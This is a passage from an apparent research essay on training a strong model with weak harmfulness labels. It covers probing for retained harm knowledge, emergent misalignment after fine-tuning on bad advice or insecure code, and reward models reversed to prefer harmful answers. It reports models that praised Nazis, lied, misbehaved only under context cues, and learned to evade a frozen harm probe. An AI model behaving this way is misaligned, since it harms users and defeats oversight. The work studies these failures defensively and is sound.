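They found a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if they brought it back before the deterioration, but was significantly worse at relearning it afterwards.

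Researchers could therefore test the student by measuring how fast it relearns. They would teach it a few facts about dangerous substances and compare its progress on related facts with that of the untrained version and of a model that never knew the chemistry. Fast recovery would suggest that the student had kept most of the knowledge.

These results suggest that a student is more likely to have unused knowledge after a short period of training than after a long one. However, weak labels could do damage sooner, because they contradict what the student knows about harm, whereas the English texts didn't contradict the model's French. Ordinary fine-tuning can also erase facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which examines how models learn facts from a structured vocabulary, fine-tuned models forgot some facts they had previously got right. Whether a fact survived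 depended mainly on whether the training reinforced it, and harmlessness labels reinforce very little chemistry.

### Asking the student

The simplest test is to ask the student the same factual questions it answered before training, and to ask it what someone could do with a full answer to the request. If it answers correctly for both the request and its twin, it still has the knowledge.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret. Training on one-word verdicts may have made the student worse at answering any open question. Asking equally difficult chemistry questions unrelated to danger would help to check this. A student that has become a human simulator might also answer as a layperson would, regardless of what it knows. Failing only on the questions about dangerous substances would therefore show that the labels affected those answers, but not that they erased the knowledge.

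Researchers can also ask for the verdict in a different form. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe what the user wants to do and ask the model whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmful request is a word the model normally uses when agreeing to help, so a habit of refusing or complying can't produce the right answer by itself.

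For a student trained on weak verdicts, this question may still be too close to the training task. A comparison would be further from it. The student could be shown the harmful request and its twin and asked which would worry a chemist more. Because this asks for a chemist's view, a student that has learned to judge like a layperson should be less likely to do so. Suppose it calls both requests permissible in all 42 pairs from one field, but picks the harmful request in 36 of them when asked to compare. Guessing would give about 21, so the student must still have much of the relevant knowledge.

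### Separate internal signals for harm and refusal

A student may have knowledge that none of these questions bring out, so researchers also look at its internal states. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer. Researchers use a probe to find a direction in these numbers, which is a weighted combination that tends to be higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

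A probe's result can depend on which token's state it reads. In a chat model, the software adds a few fixed tokens from its chat template after the user's request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's states at the last token of the request with its states at the last token of the template, just before the answer begins. Harmful requests that the model had accepted looked more like other harmful requests at the end of the request, but more like accepted harmless requests at the end of the template. The earlier state seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one what the model is about to do.

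Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions would score 1). Moving the model's state for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to the harm question from "No" to "Certainly", while moving it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is evidence that the model's judgment of harm depends on the harmfulness direction, which a probe alone could not show.

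Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models' refusals weakened, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. This gives some reason to hope that an assistant would still recognize harm after learning to answer dangerous requests because a lay labeler approved of the answers. We can infer less about a classifier trained to call those requests permissible, because it is trained directly on judgments of harm.

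### Harmfulness signals after benign fine-tuning

Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models trained on such data could still distinguish harmful requests internally. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five ordinary datasets of instructions, code, school mathematics and medical exam questions. For most versions they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but for 18 they trained all the weights.

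Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to every fine-tuned version, using another 288 requests of each kind. Frozen probes show whether the information is still present in the same form as before, while probes retrained on each version would show only that it is present in some form.

They measured separation as the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores, and compared it with the separation in the original model:

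retention = separation after fine-tuning / separation before fine-tuning

If the average scores were 4 spreads apart before training and are 2 apart afterwards, retention is 0.5.

Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The frozen probe still worked as well as before at the end of the request in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Retention fell at the end of the template, especially where refusals had weakened. The table gives the median retention for several kinds of reading.

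| Reading | End of request, refusals weakened | End of request, refusals kept | End of template, refusals weakened | End of template, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe retrained on each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

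Retraining the probe recovered some of the separation at the end of the template, so fine-tuning had only rearranged some of the information that seemed lost. The probe for request length also did worse there, which means fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. But the harmfulness reading followed behavior much more closely. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Within a version, the requests it complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

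A researcher who probed only the end of the template could therefore wrongly conclude that the student had lost its knowledge of harm. For the same reason, an accurate probe result at the end of the request doesn't predict a correct verdict. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change at the end of the template causes the weaker refusals.

Their result may not extend to harm that only experts can see. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, where most requests are plainly harmful, and none of the training data taught the models that something harmful was permissible. The probes were also weaker on unfamiliar requests. When applied at the end of the request with the threshold from the original data, they flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, even before fine-tuning.

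Burns and colleagues did use weak labels in an earlier experiment. They fine-tuned the student on them, then trained a linear probe on its states with correct labels. The probe reached 78% accuracy, closing 60% of the gap between a probe on the original model and full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the student's states. But this result is an average over ordinary language tasks, and the answers could have become easier to read everywhere except in the labeler's blind spot.

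### Hazards that a clinical model missed

The study closest to expert-only harm concerns medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave models 400 messages and notes about patients. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous. Some hazards, such as suicide risk, would worry anyone. It takes medical knowledge to recognize others, such as drug interactions and medicines that are unsafe for people with kidney disease.

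Qwen 2.5 7B, a general chat model, recognized only 65 of the 144 hazards. Yet a probe on its internal states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model had nearly all the knowledge it needed but did not use it.

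The gap is probably not that large, because the software counted a hazard as recognized only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". It could miss an answer that told the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. Refining the set of phrases reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39.

The probe may also have relied on the style of the cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, but 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that called every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign would correctly classify 92% of the hazardous cases and 73% of the benign ones, giving an AUROC of 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine the words, which suggests that much of the information was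 in surface features of the text.

Comparing an AUROC of 98% with a detection rate of 45% is misleading too. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while the detection rate depends on how readily the model flags a hazard. Two models could rank the cases equally well and still detect very different numbers of hazards if one flagged them more readily. The probe was also trained on the physicians' verdicts on similar cases, whereas the model received only a prompt.

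Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models use what the probe had found by changing their internal states while they answered, which is called steering. The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it lost. Concept steering used Steerling-8B, a model built around labeled medical concepts, and the other methods used Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
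|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Strengthening hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting states toward detected hazards, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting states toward detected hazards, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

At ten times the standard strength, the best method corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the correct detections, a net gain of 15 hazards. At the standard strength, it corrected five misses and lost five correct detections. The method's direction came from the same cases used to test it, which may inflate the result. The comparison also leaves out false alarms on benign cases.

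A model may have the knowledge even when steering gives poor results. The information may be spread over several layers, so that later layers undo a change to one of them, as Basu and colleagues suggest for the features that had no effect. But if a probe detects a signal and changing it hardly affects the answers, the model may not use that signal. The study got these results without training on weak labels, so researchers need to probe the student before training as well. Otherwise, they could wrongly conclude that the labels made the student stop using knowledge it already wasn't using.

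### What probes actually detect

A probe can score well without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets used in training. Simple word-count classifiers did almost as well. The probes were much less accurate on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained on a different set of forbidden questions, classified only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench as harmful.

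Wang and colleagues then kept the form of the harmful prompts but replaced the dangerous content, for example by turning a question about a bomb into one about bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts, the probes usually classified them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical phrasing and alarming words instead of the meaning of harm.

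Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, obtained a more mixed result. He trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt absent from training, compared with 0.73 for a text-only classifier, so they were detecting something beyond the words.

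On a second collection, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were at least partly detecting the appearance of harm.

Expert-only harms lack that appearance. A probe trained on openly harmful requests could miss the question about the routine reaction even if the student knows what the product is for, so its failure would be weak evidence that the student lacks this knowledge. Training the probe on expert-only harms avoids this problem, but the probe might instead learn which technical terms the experts usually flag. It would then succeed even if the student knew nothing about those terms.

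The probe's training labels also have to come from specialists. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used a language model to label the training data for probes that detect help with cyberattacks. When only experts can recognize the harm, a judge that misses it would mislabel those examples, and the probe would learn to miss it too.

### A convincing probe test

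Benign twins are the best protection against probes that rely on vocabulary, but they have to share the relevant words with the dangerous requests. Suppose remedy A is dangerous with B and C is dangerous with D, while A with D and C with B are both safe. The two dangerous requests then contain the same four remedies as the two safe ones, so counting words can't separate them. A probe that ranks the dangerous requests higher on combinations it never saw in training must be using information about how the remedies interact.

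This is harder for the drug with an obscure name, because the name itself distinguishes the request from its twin. In that case, the researchers should test the probe on substances absent from its training data. They should also use the same labels to train a text-only classifier and a probe on a small model that lacks the chemistry knowledge. If either performs as well as the probe on the student, the student probe's result is not evidence of the student's knowledge.

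Length and format need to match too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests probes for cyberattack requests, found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones. Thresholds also transfer poorly between collections. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other collection. Counting the pairs in which the harmful request scores above its twin is safer because it requires no threshold.

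A stronger test is to train the probe on some specialties, such as medicine and pharmacology, and test it on another, such as chemistry. Success would be difficult to explain by vocabulary and would suggest that the student represents harm similarly across these fields. Failure would be ambiguous, because the student could still represent a chemical as dangerous, but in a different way from a dangerous combination of medicines. Zhao and colleagues report in a forum post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk. If the probe fails on chemistry, the researchers can instead train it on some chemicals and test it on others.

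The researchers should run the same test on several versions of the student, using a probe trained on the untrained version and then frozen. A frozen probe can still work after the model changes. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to eight successors with further training, and the probes' AUROCs on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the frozen probe fails on a version of the student, the researchers should train a new one on that version before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

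The table shows three possible results for 42 pairs of requests that the weak-label version passes. It gives the number of pairs in which a newly trained probe ranks the harmful request above its twin. The removed-cases version was trained on the weak labels without the expert-only harms.

| Untrained version | Weak-label version | Removed-cases version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 35 | 36 | The student has unused knowledge |
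| 36 | 22 | 35 | The wrong labels damaged the knowledge or made it harder to read |
| 36 | 22 | 21 | Training did so even without the wrong labels |

Guessing would give a score of about 21, and a score of 28 or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Even a score near chance, such as 22, can't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a linear probe may miss information that is spread across layers or stored in a more complicated form. The case for a real loss would be much stronger if the student also answered the factual questions poorly and relearned slowly.

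A high probe score does not show whether the student can use the information. To test this, the researchers can shift the student's states along the probe's direction and see whether its verdicts on the harmful requests change while those on the twins stay the same. They should also keep this probe out of any later training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained to satisfy a frozen probe learned to evade it and kept their harmful behavior. Training with continuously updated probes reduced that behavior, and a new probe could still detect harmfulness.

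## Checking whether the wrong labels spread to other harms

A student that recognizes a harm but learns to call it permissible may also change in ways that a test of whether it copies wrong labels doesn't detect. Suppose the student can tell that the compound in a request is a controlled drug, but the labeler didn't know what the compound was and marked the request permissible. Someone who knew and didn't care would have chosen the same label, so the two cases look identical in the training data. If training pushes the student to treat the label as coming from someone who didn't care, the student could start to accept other kinds of harm too.

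This can happen without the student reasoning about the labeler, because training strengthens whatever internal patterns make the labels more probable. A model pretrained on human writing has learned how both malicious and ignorant people talk. If the patterns for malice help predict the wrong labels, training can strengthen those patterns, and the student may then behave maliciously in other ways.

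### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this kind of spread in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

In one control, the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and Betley and colleagues found no such spread. This suggests that the reason for the bad code mattered, not just the code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that GPT-4.1 does misbehave after the same training if the test questions resemble the training prompts.

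When only experts can see a harm, it matters whether subtle errors spread to other harms as much as obvious ones do. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and personal finance, and produced correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each area. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones gave more technical detail and looked more plausible.

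Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either subtly or obviously wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. On average, the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. The scoring may explain part of that difference, because the grader treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Even so, subtle errors caused about as much broad misalignment as obvious ones, which is a bad sign for harms that only experts can see.

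Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into many separate features. They found one feature that is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This fits the idea that training on bad answers strengthens a pattern for a bad character.

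Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this explanation. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal states, then scored how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers were. Answers tended to be more harmful when prompts were closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the data without changing its content also cut the misalignment by about half on average.

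On this view, wrong labels on chemistry requests would mainly affect how the model handles similar requests. The effects of training on wrong answers may also spread very little. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no misalignment after training on incorrect advice, but a great deal after training on answers in the voice of an evil character.

### When the student knows the answer is wrong

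Whether the wrong labels spread to other harms may depend on whether the student still knows they are wrong. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this with content that was false but harmless. They generated wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then had a model rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. They sorted the results into five levels and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each.

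In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. In all four fields, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. After training, the models wrote the kind of wrong answers they had been trained on, but on multiple-choice questions they still gave the correct option a higher probability.

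Worse errors differ in other ways too, so the researchers also compared two ways of teaching the same false facts. They chose 12 recent events and invented a false outcome for each. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false outcome was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training.

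The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Within that set, models in which a probe still detected the true fact more strongly also became more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96).

If harmlessness labels work the same way, a student with unused knowledge is more likely to become broadly misaligned than one that has lost the knowledge. A stronger student could also be at greater risk, because it recognizes more of the wrong labels as wrong. But 12 facts are a small sample, and answers from a model that is hiding something may contain signs of it. A simple word-count classifier could tell the two sets apart. Marking a request permissible also differs from stating a false fact, because it is partly a judgment of value.

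In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why harmful behavior can spread while the model's knowledge stays intact. They removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, choosing those that contributed most to harmful answers and least to ordinary ones. Parameters identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also supported harmful answers about other types, such as hate speech. After the removal, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. Training on dangerous chemistry answers could therefore strengthen parameters that contribute to many kinds of harmful answers without changing what the model knows about those harms.

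### Reward models

The experiments so far trained models on answers, but harmlessness labels are often used to train a reward model. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether misalignment spreads in reward models too. They fine-tuned two strong open reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. Each pair contained a sound answer and a harmful one, and the label always marked the harmful one as better.

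They tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model so that the reward models couldn't succeed by recognizing one writer's style. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label marked the more polite one as better. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer.

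| Test pairs | Before training | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight fields | 0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| Medicine | 0 | 22.2 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Finance | 0 | 3.0 | 83.0 | 100 |
| Home safety | 0 | 11.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2.0 | 55.0 | 90.0 |
| General open-ended questions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 36.9 |

The last row comes from a separate set of 800 pairs on eight general questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world. The reversal was much weaker on these pairs than in the advice fields. The Qwen-based model gave similar results in the eight fields. It chose the harmful response in 91.5% of pairs after medical training and 95.7% after financial training.

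The same data had less effect on ordinary language models. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B assigned the harmful answer a higher probability in 24.8% of the test pairs. This share rose to between 54% and 56% after fine-tuning on the harmful answers, and to between 67% and 71% after direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the pairs themselves. These figures aren't fully comparable with those for the reward models, because they are based on a text's probability rather than a rating of its quality. When the models answered the general questions themselves, those fine-tuned on harmful answers gave misaligned answers in 1.2% to 8% of cases. Those trained on the pairs gave no misaligned answers out of 800.

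A standard benchmark would hardly have revealed the problem. The Llama-based reward model originally scored 83.8 overall on RewardBench 2. Its score fell by only 4.8 points after financial training and 5.3 after medical training, and remained higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's. Its safety score fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points, but it still chose the safe answer in most cases. It had learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harm in general.

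Puri and Prakash traced the reversal to two changes inside the reward model. The model computes an internal state h at the last token of an answer and compares it with a direction w, which hardly changed during training:

score = |w| × |h| × cos α

Here α is the angle between h and w, so a smaller angle means a higher score. In the original Llama-based model, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones, a gap of 14.9°.

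The first change, compression, made the internal states for sound and harmful answers nearly the same. It also happened in the politeness control, where the gap shrank to about 1.2° but the sound answers stayed closer to w. The second change, a small rotation, happened only with harmful training data and left the harmful answers 1.1° to 1.4° closer to w than the sound ones. Compression came first in both reward models. After 10 of the 63 training steps, most of the gap had gone, but the models still scored the sound answer higher in at least 92% of pairs.

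Compression alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model has learned to prefer harm, but it may leave the model with little protection. In the control, the average margin in favor of sound answers fell from 2.8 to 1.3 times its standard deviation. Lay labels might have a similar effect, so researchers should record the margins between scores as well as which answer wins. Puri and Prakash haven't shown that compression is necessary for the reversal, and language models trained on the same pairs changed their preferences without it.

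They also didn't use the altered reward models to train an assistant. The OpenAI experiments make it likely that some of the effect would carry over to the assistant. When Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, o3-mini became broadly misaligned too.

### How a lay labeler's mistakes differ

The errors in this reward-model training data are easier to see than a lay labeler's mistakes. The prompt used to generate the harmful medical answers specified "plainly bad advice, not an expert-only technicality". But some examples are less plain. In one, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The harmful answer tells the parents that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, and the sound answer tells them to have the child seen that day. Many laypeople might approve the harmful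 answer, so some of these pairs may be close to expert-only harm.

The victim can also differ. Bad advice hurts the person who asked for it, as does an answer about the two dangerous remedies, but an accurate answer about making a chemical weapon helps the person who asked and harms others. Training on answers of this last kind could make a model more willing to help anyone with anything, which is different from being more willing to mislead users.

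A student that only sorts requests never writes a harmful answer during training, which may affect where wrong labels cause problems. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on misaligned answers from 12 combinations of three subjects and four tasks, such as giving medical advice or summarizing texts about sport. Misalignment transferred more strongly to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. A classifier trained on wrong chemistry labels might therefore start to label dangerous requests in other fields as safe while still conversing normally.

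The most important difference is the share of wrong labels. Every pair in the harmful reward-model training was wrong, whereas a lay labeler is right about most requests. In the earlier example of 1,000 plain harms and 100 expert-only harms, suppose a student learned "harm is acceptable" and gave all 1,100 requests a 10% probability of a harmful label. Because the labeler marks nearly all the plain harms correctly, this student would have a log loss of about 2,225 nats, compared with 231 for a student that accepts harm only in technical requests, so training strongly favors the narrower rule. Without the plain harms in the data, the two rules would fit equally well, and the labels would not prevent the spread.

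Experiments with mixed data partly support this. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were wrong. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples to cause even mild misalignment. At 5%, the models passed the tests, although the toxic persona feature was already more active than before.

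In a training set of 10,000 requests, the labeler's 90 errors on harms that only experts can see are 0.9% of all labels but about 8% of the labels on harmful requests. The 8% figure may be more relevant, because a correct label on a harmless request is no evidence about whether harm is acceptable.

Correct labels may also confine the misbehavior to one context instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset of recipes that resembles a blind spot unusually well. Poisonous ingredients appeared only in recipes for fish dishes. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers set the same questions on a fishing trip or in the maritime industry, some answers were misaligned, as many as 8.7% for one question.

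Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. For a student trained on lay labels, the equivalent cue would be dry technical wording. The student might refuse an openly violent request but accept the same request worded like a laboratory manual, even in a field where the labeler made no mistakes.

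### Which wrong examples matter most

Some wrong examples contribute more to a model's misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated the contribution of each of 5,900 pieces of bad advice. They compared the change that each example makes to the model with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. To check the estimates, they removed some of the examples and retrained the model 12 times.

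When the model was trained on all the bad career advice, 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A model trained only on the least influential examples also became misaligned, so those examples were still harmful.

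Training a model on only a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced the full effect. The OpenAI mixtures with 5% incorrect data also had 300 incorrect answers, but the other 5,700 were correct and the tests showed no misalignment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different advice, but it suggests that the correct examples around the errors matter more than the number of errors.

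A developer with lay labels would benefit from knowing whether errors that only experts can see are among the influential ones, but no one seems to have tested this. Ordinary harm filters are a poor guide to which examples are influential, since Paulo and colleagues found that removing the examples a safety classifier scored as most harmful made no significant difference. The most influential examples also varied between models, so results from a small model would only partly apply to the strong student.

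The closest data to expert-level errors are real people's answers on a chemistry forum. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Since even the upvoted answers had this effect, only the difference between the two sets can count as evidence about errors. Readers may also downvote an answer for being rude or off-topic, so the difference may not come from bad chemistry alone.

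### An experiment with expert-only errors

A direct test would vary the share of expert-only errors in the training labels and look for harm in fields without those errors. For example, each training set could contain 5,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. Chemistry requests whose harm only an expert can see, wrongly labeled "permissible", would make up 0%, 5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the harmful requests. The rest would be plainly harmful requests with correct labels.

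In this design, the number of errors rises along with their share. A second series could separate their effects by holding the number of errors at 250 and adding 250, 750 or 4,750 correctly labeled plain harms, which gives error shares of 50%, 25% and 5%. If the spread depends on the share, it should shrink as more plain harms are added.

Each training set also needs a copy with expert labels, to show how much of any change comes from training on chemistry requests rather than from the wrong labels. Another copy should have the same number of wrong labels on obvious harms, to show whether errors that only experts can see spread more or less than obvious ones.

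A further comparison is needed to test whether the student can mistake a labeler's ignorance for approval. Researchers can sort the expert-only harms by whether the student understood them before training, then train one copy with wrong labels only on the harms it understood and another with wrong labels only on the harms it didn't. Both copies get the same number of wrong labels, and these are equally hard for a layperson to spot. If only the first copy becomes more permissive in other fields, the spread depends on the student recognizing the harm. If both do, the student has probably just learned to accept technical requests.

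The test questions should cover fields at different distances from chemistry, such as pharmacology, computer security and personal relationships. For each field, the researchers would record the student's verdicts on plain harms and their benign twins, because a student that learned only to sort requests would most likely change by giving more permissive verdicts. They would ask each question once in everyday language and once in technical language, to catch misbehavior that appears only when the wording is technical.

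Students that write answers need a broader test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides one, with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. The test leaves out prompts on the subject of the training data and compares each model with itself before fine-tuning. It also tracks refusals, coherence and general ability, so that a model that is merely confused doesn't count as misaligned. Scoring each kind of behavior separately is important because Domingues and colleagues found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

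Asking the student about its own values would not be enough to tell whether the wrong labels had spread to other harms. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave fine-tuned models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which was more like them. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one, although they too gave many harmful answers.

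Weckauff and colleagues also found more harmful behavior when they took the worst of ten answers to each question instead of a single answer, so the experiment needs several answers to each question as well as many different questions. Even if none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate of misalignment could be as high as 0.4%.

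## Methods for correcting what the labeler missed

If a student copies its labeler's errors, experts could relabel the training data, but at the pace of the raters in *SciHazard*, 10,000 items would take 14,700 hours. Researchers have developed several methods that need less expert time, though nobody appears to have tested them on harms that only experts can see. Any prediction of how well they would correct those labels depends on how each method works and how it did on other tasks.

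The examples below use a training set of 10,000 requests, of which 8,900 are harmless, 1,000 are plain harms that any layperson would recognize, and 100 are expert-only harms. As in the earlier calculation, the lay labeler marks 950 of the plain harms and 10 of the expert-only harms as harmful.

### Reinforcing the student's own verdicts

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues rewards a student for being confident in its own verdict as well as for matching the weak label. Let p be the student's probability that a request is harmful, and let w be the weak label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for permissible. The student's verdict v is 1 if p is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

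loss = (1 − α) × CE(p, w) + α × CE(p, v)

CE is cross-entropy, the log loss of the prediction p against a label. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This is the same as training on a blended label, (1 − α) × w + α × v. Suppose the labeler marked the request about the controlled drug permissible, so w is 0, but the student predicts harmful, so v is 1. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.75, and training moves the student's probability of "harmful" toward 75% instead of zero. If the student predicts permissible, the blended label is 0, so the loss can only protect a correct verdict that the student has already reached.

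On language tasks, with the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because students repeated fewer of the labeler's mistakes. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and it helped little when labeler and student were close in size. It also had very little effect when the prompt contained the labeler's verdict, which suggests that it offers weak protection against errors that are easy to predict.

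The timing of α could also be a problem, because it starts at 0 and the student at first learns from the weak labels alone. If the student quickly learns that technical requests are permissible, v will already be 0 for the harms only experts can see when α becomes large, and the loss will then reinforce the error. Taking v from the untrained student would be one way to avoid this.

The threshold t is harder to set. Burns and colleagues reset it for every batch so that exactly half the examples were above it, which suited their balanced datasets. They found that confidence losses worked poorly when the classes were highly unbalanced, and in such cases they recommend using the labeler's predictions to set the share of examples above t.

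In the example, a share of one half would treat 5,000 requests as harmful, including at least 3,900 harmless ones. The labeler's own share is 960 in 10,000, or 9.6%, which is below the true share of 11% because the labeler's count leaves out harms it can't recognize. This makes the cut-off too high, so even a student that ranks every harm above every harmless request would have a v of 0 for 140 harms. If the student is less sure of the expert-only harms than of the plain ones, the plain harms fill all 960 places and all 100 expert-only harms count as permissible.

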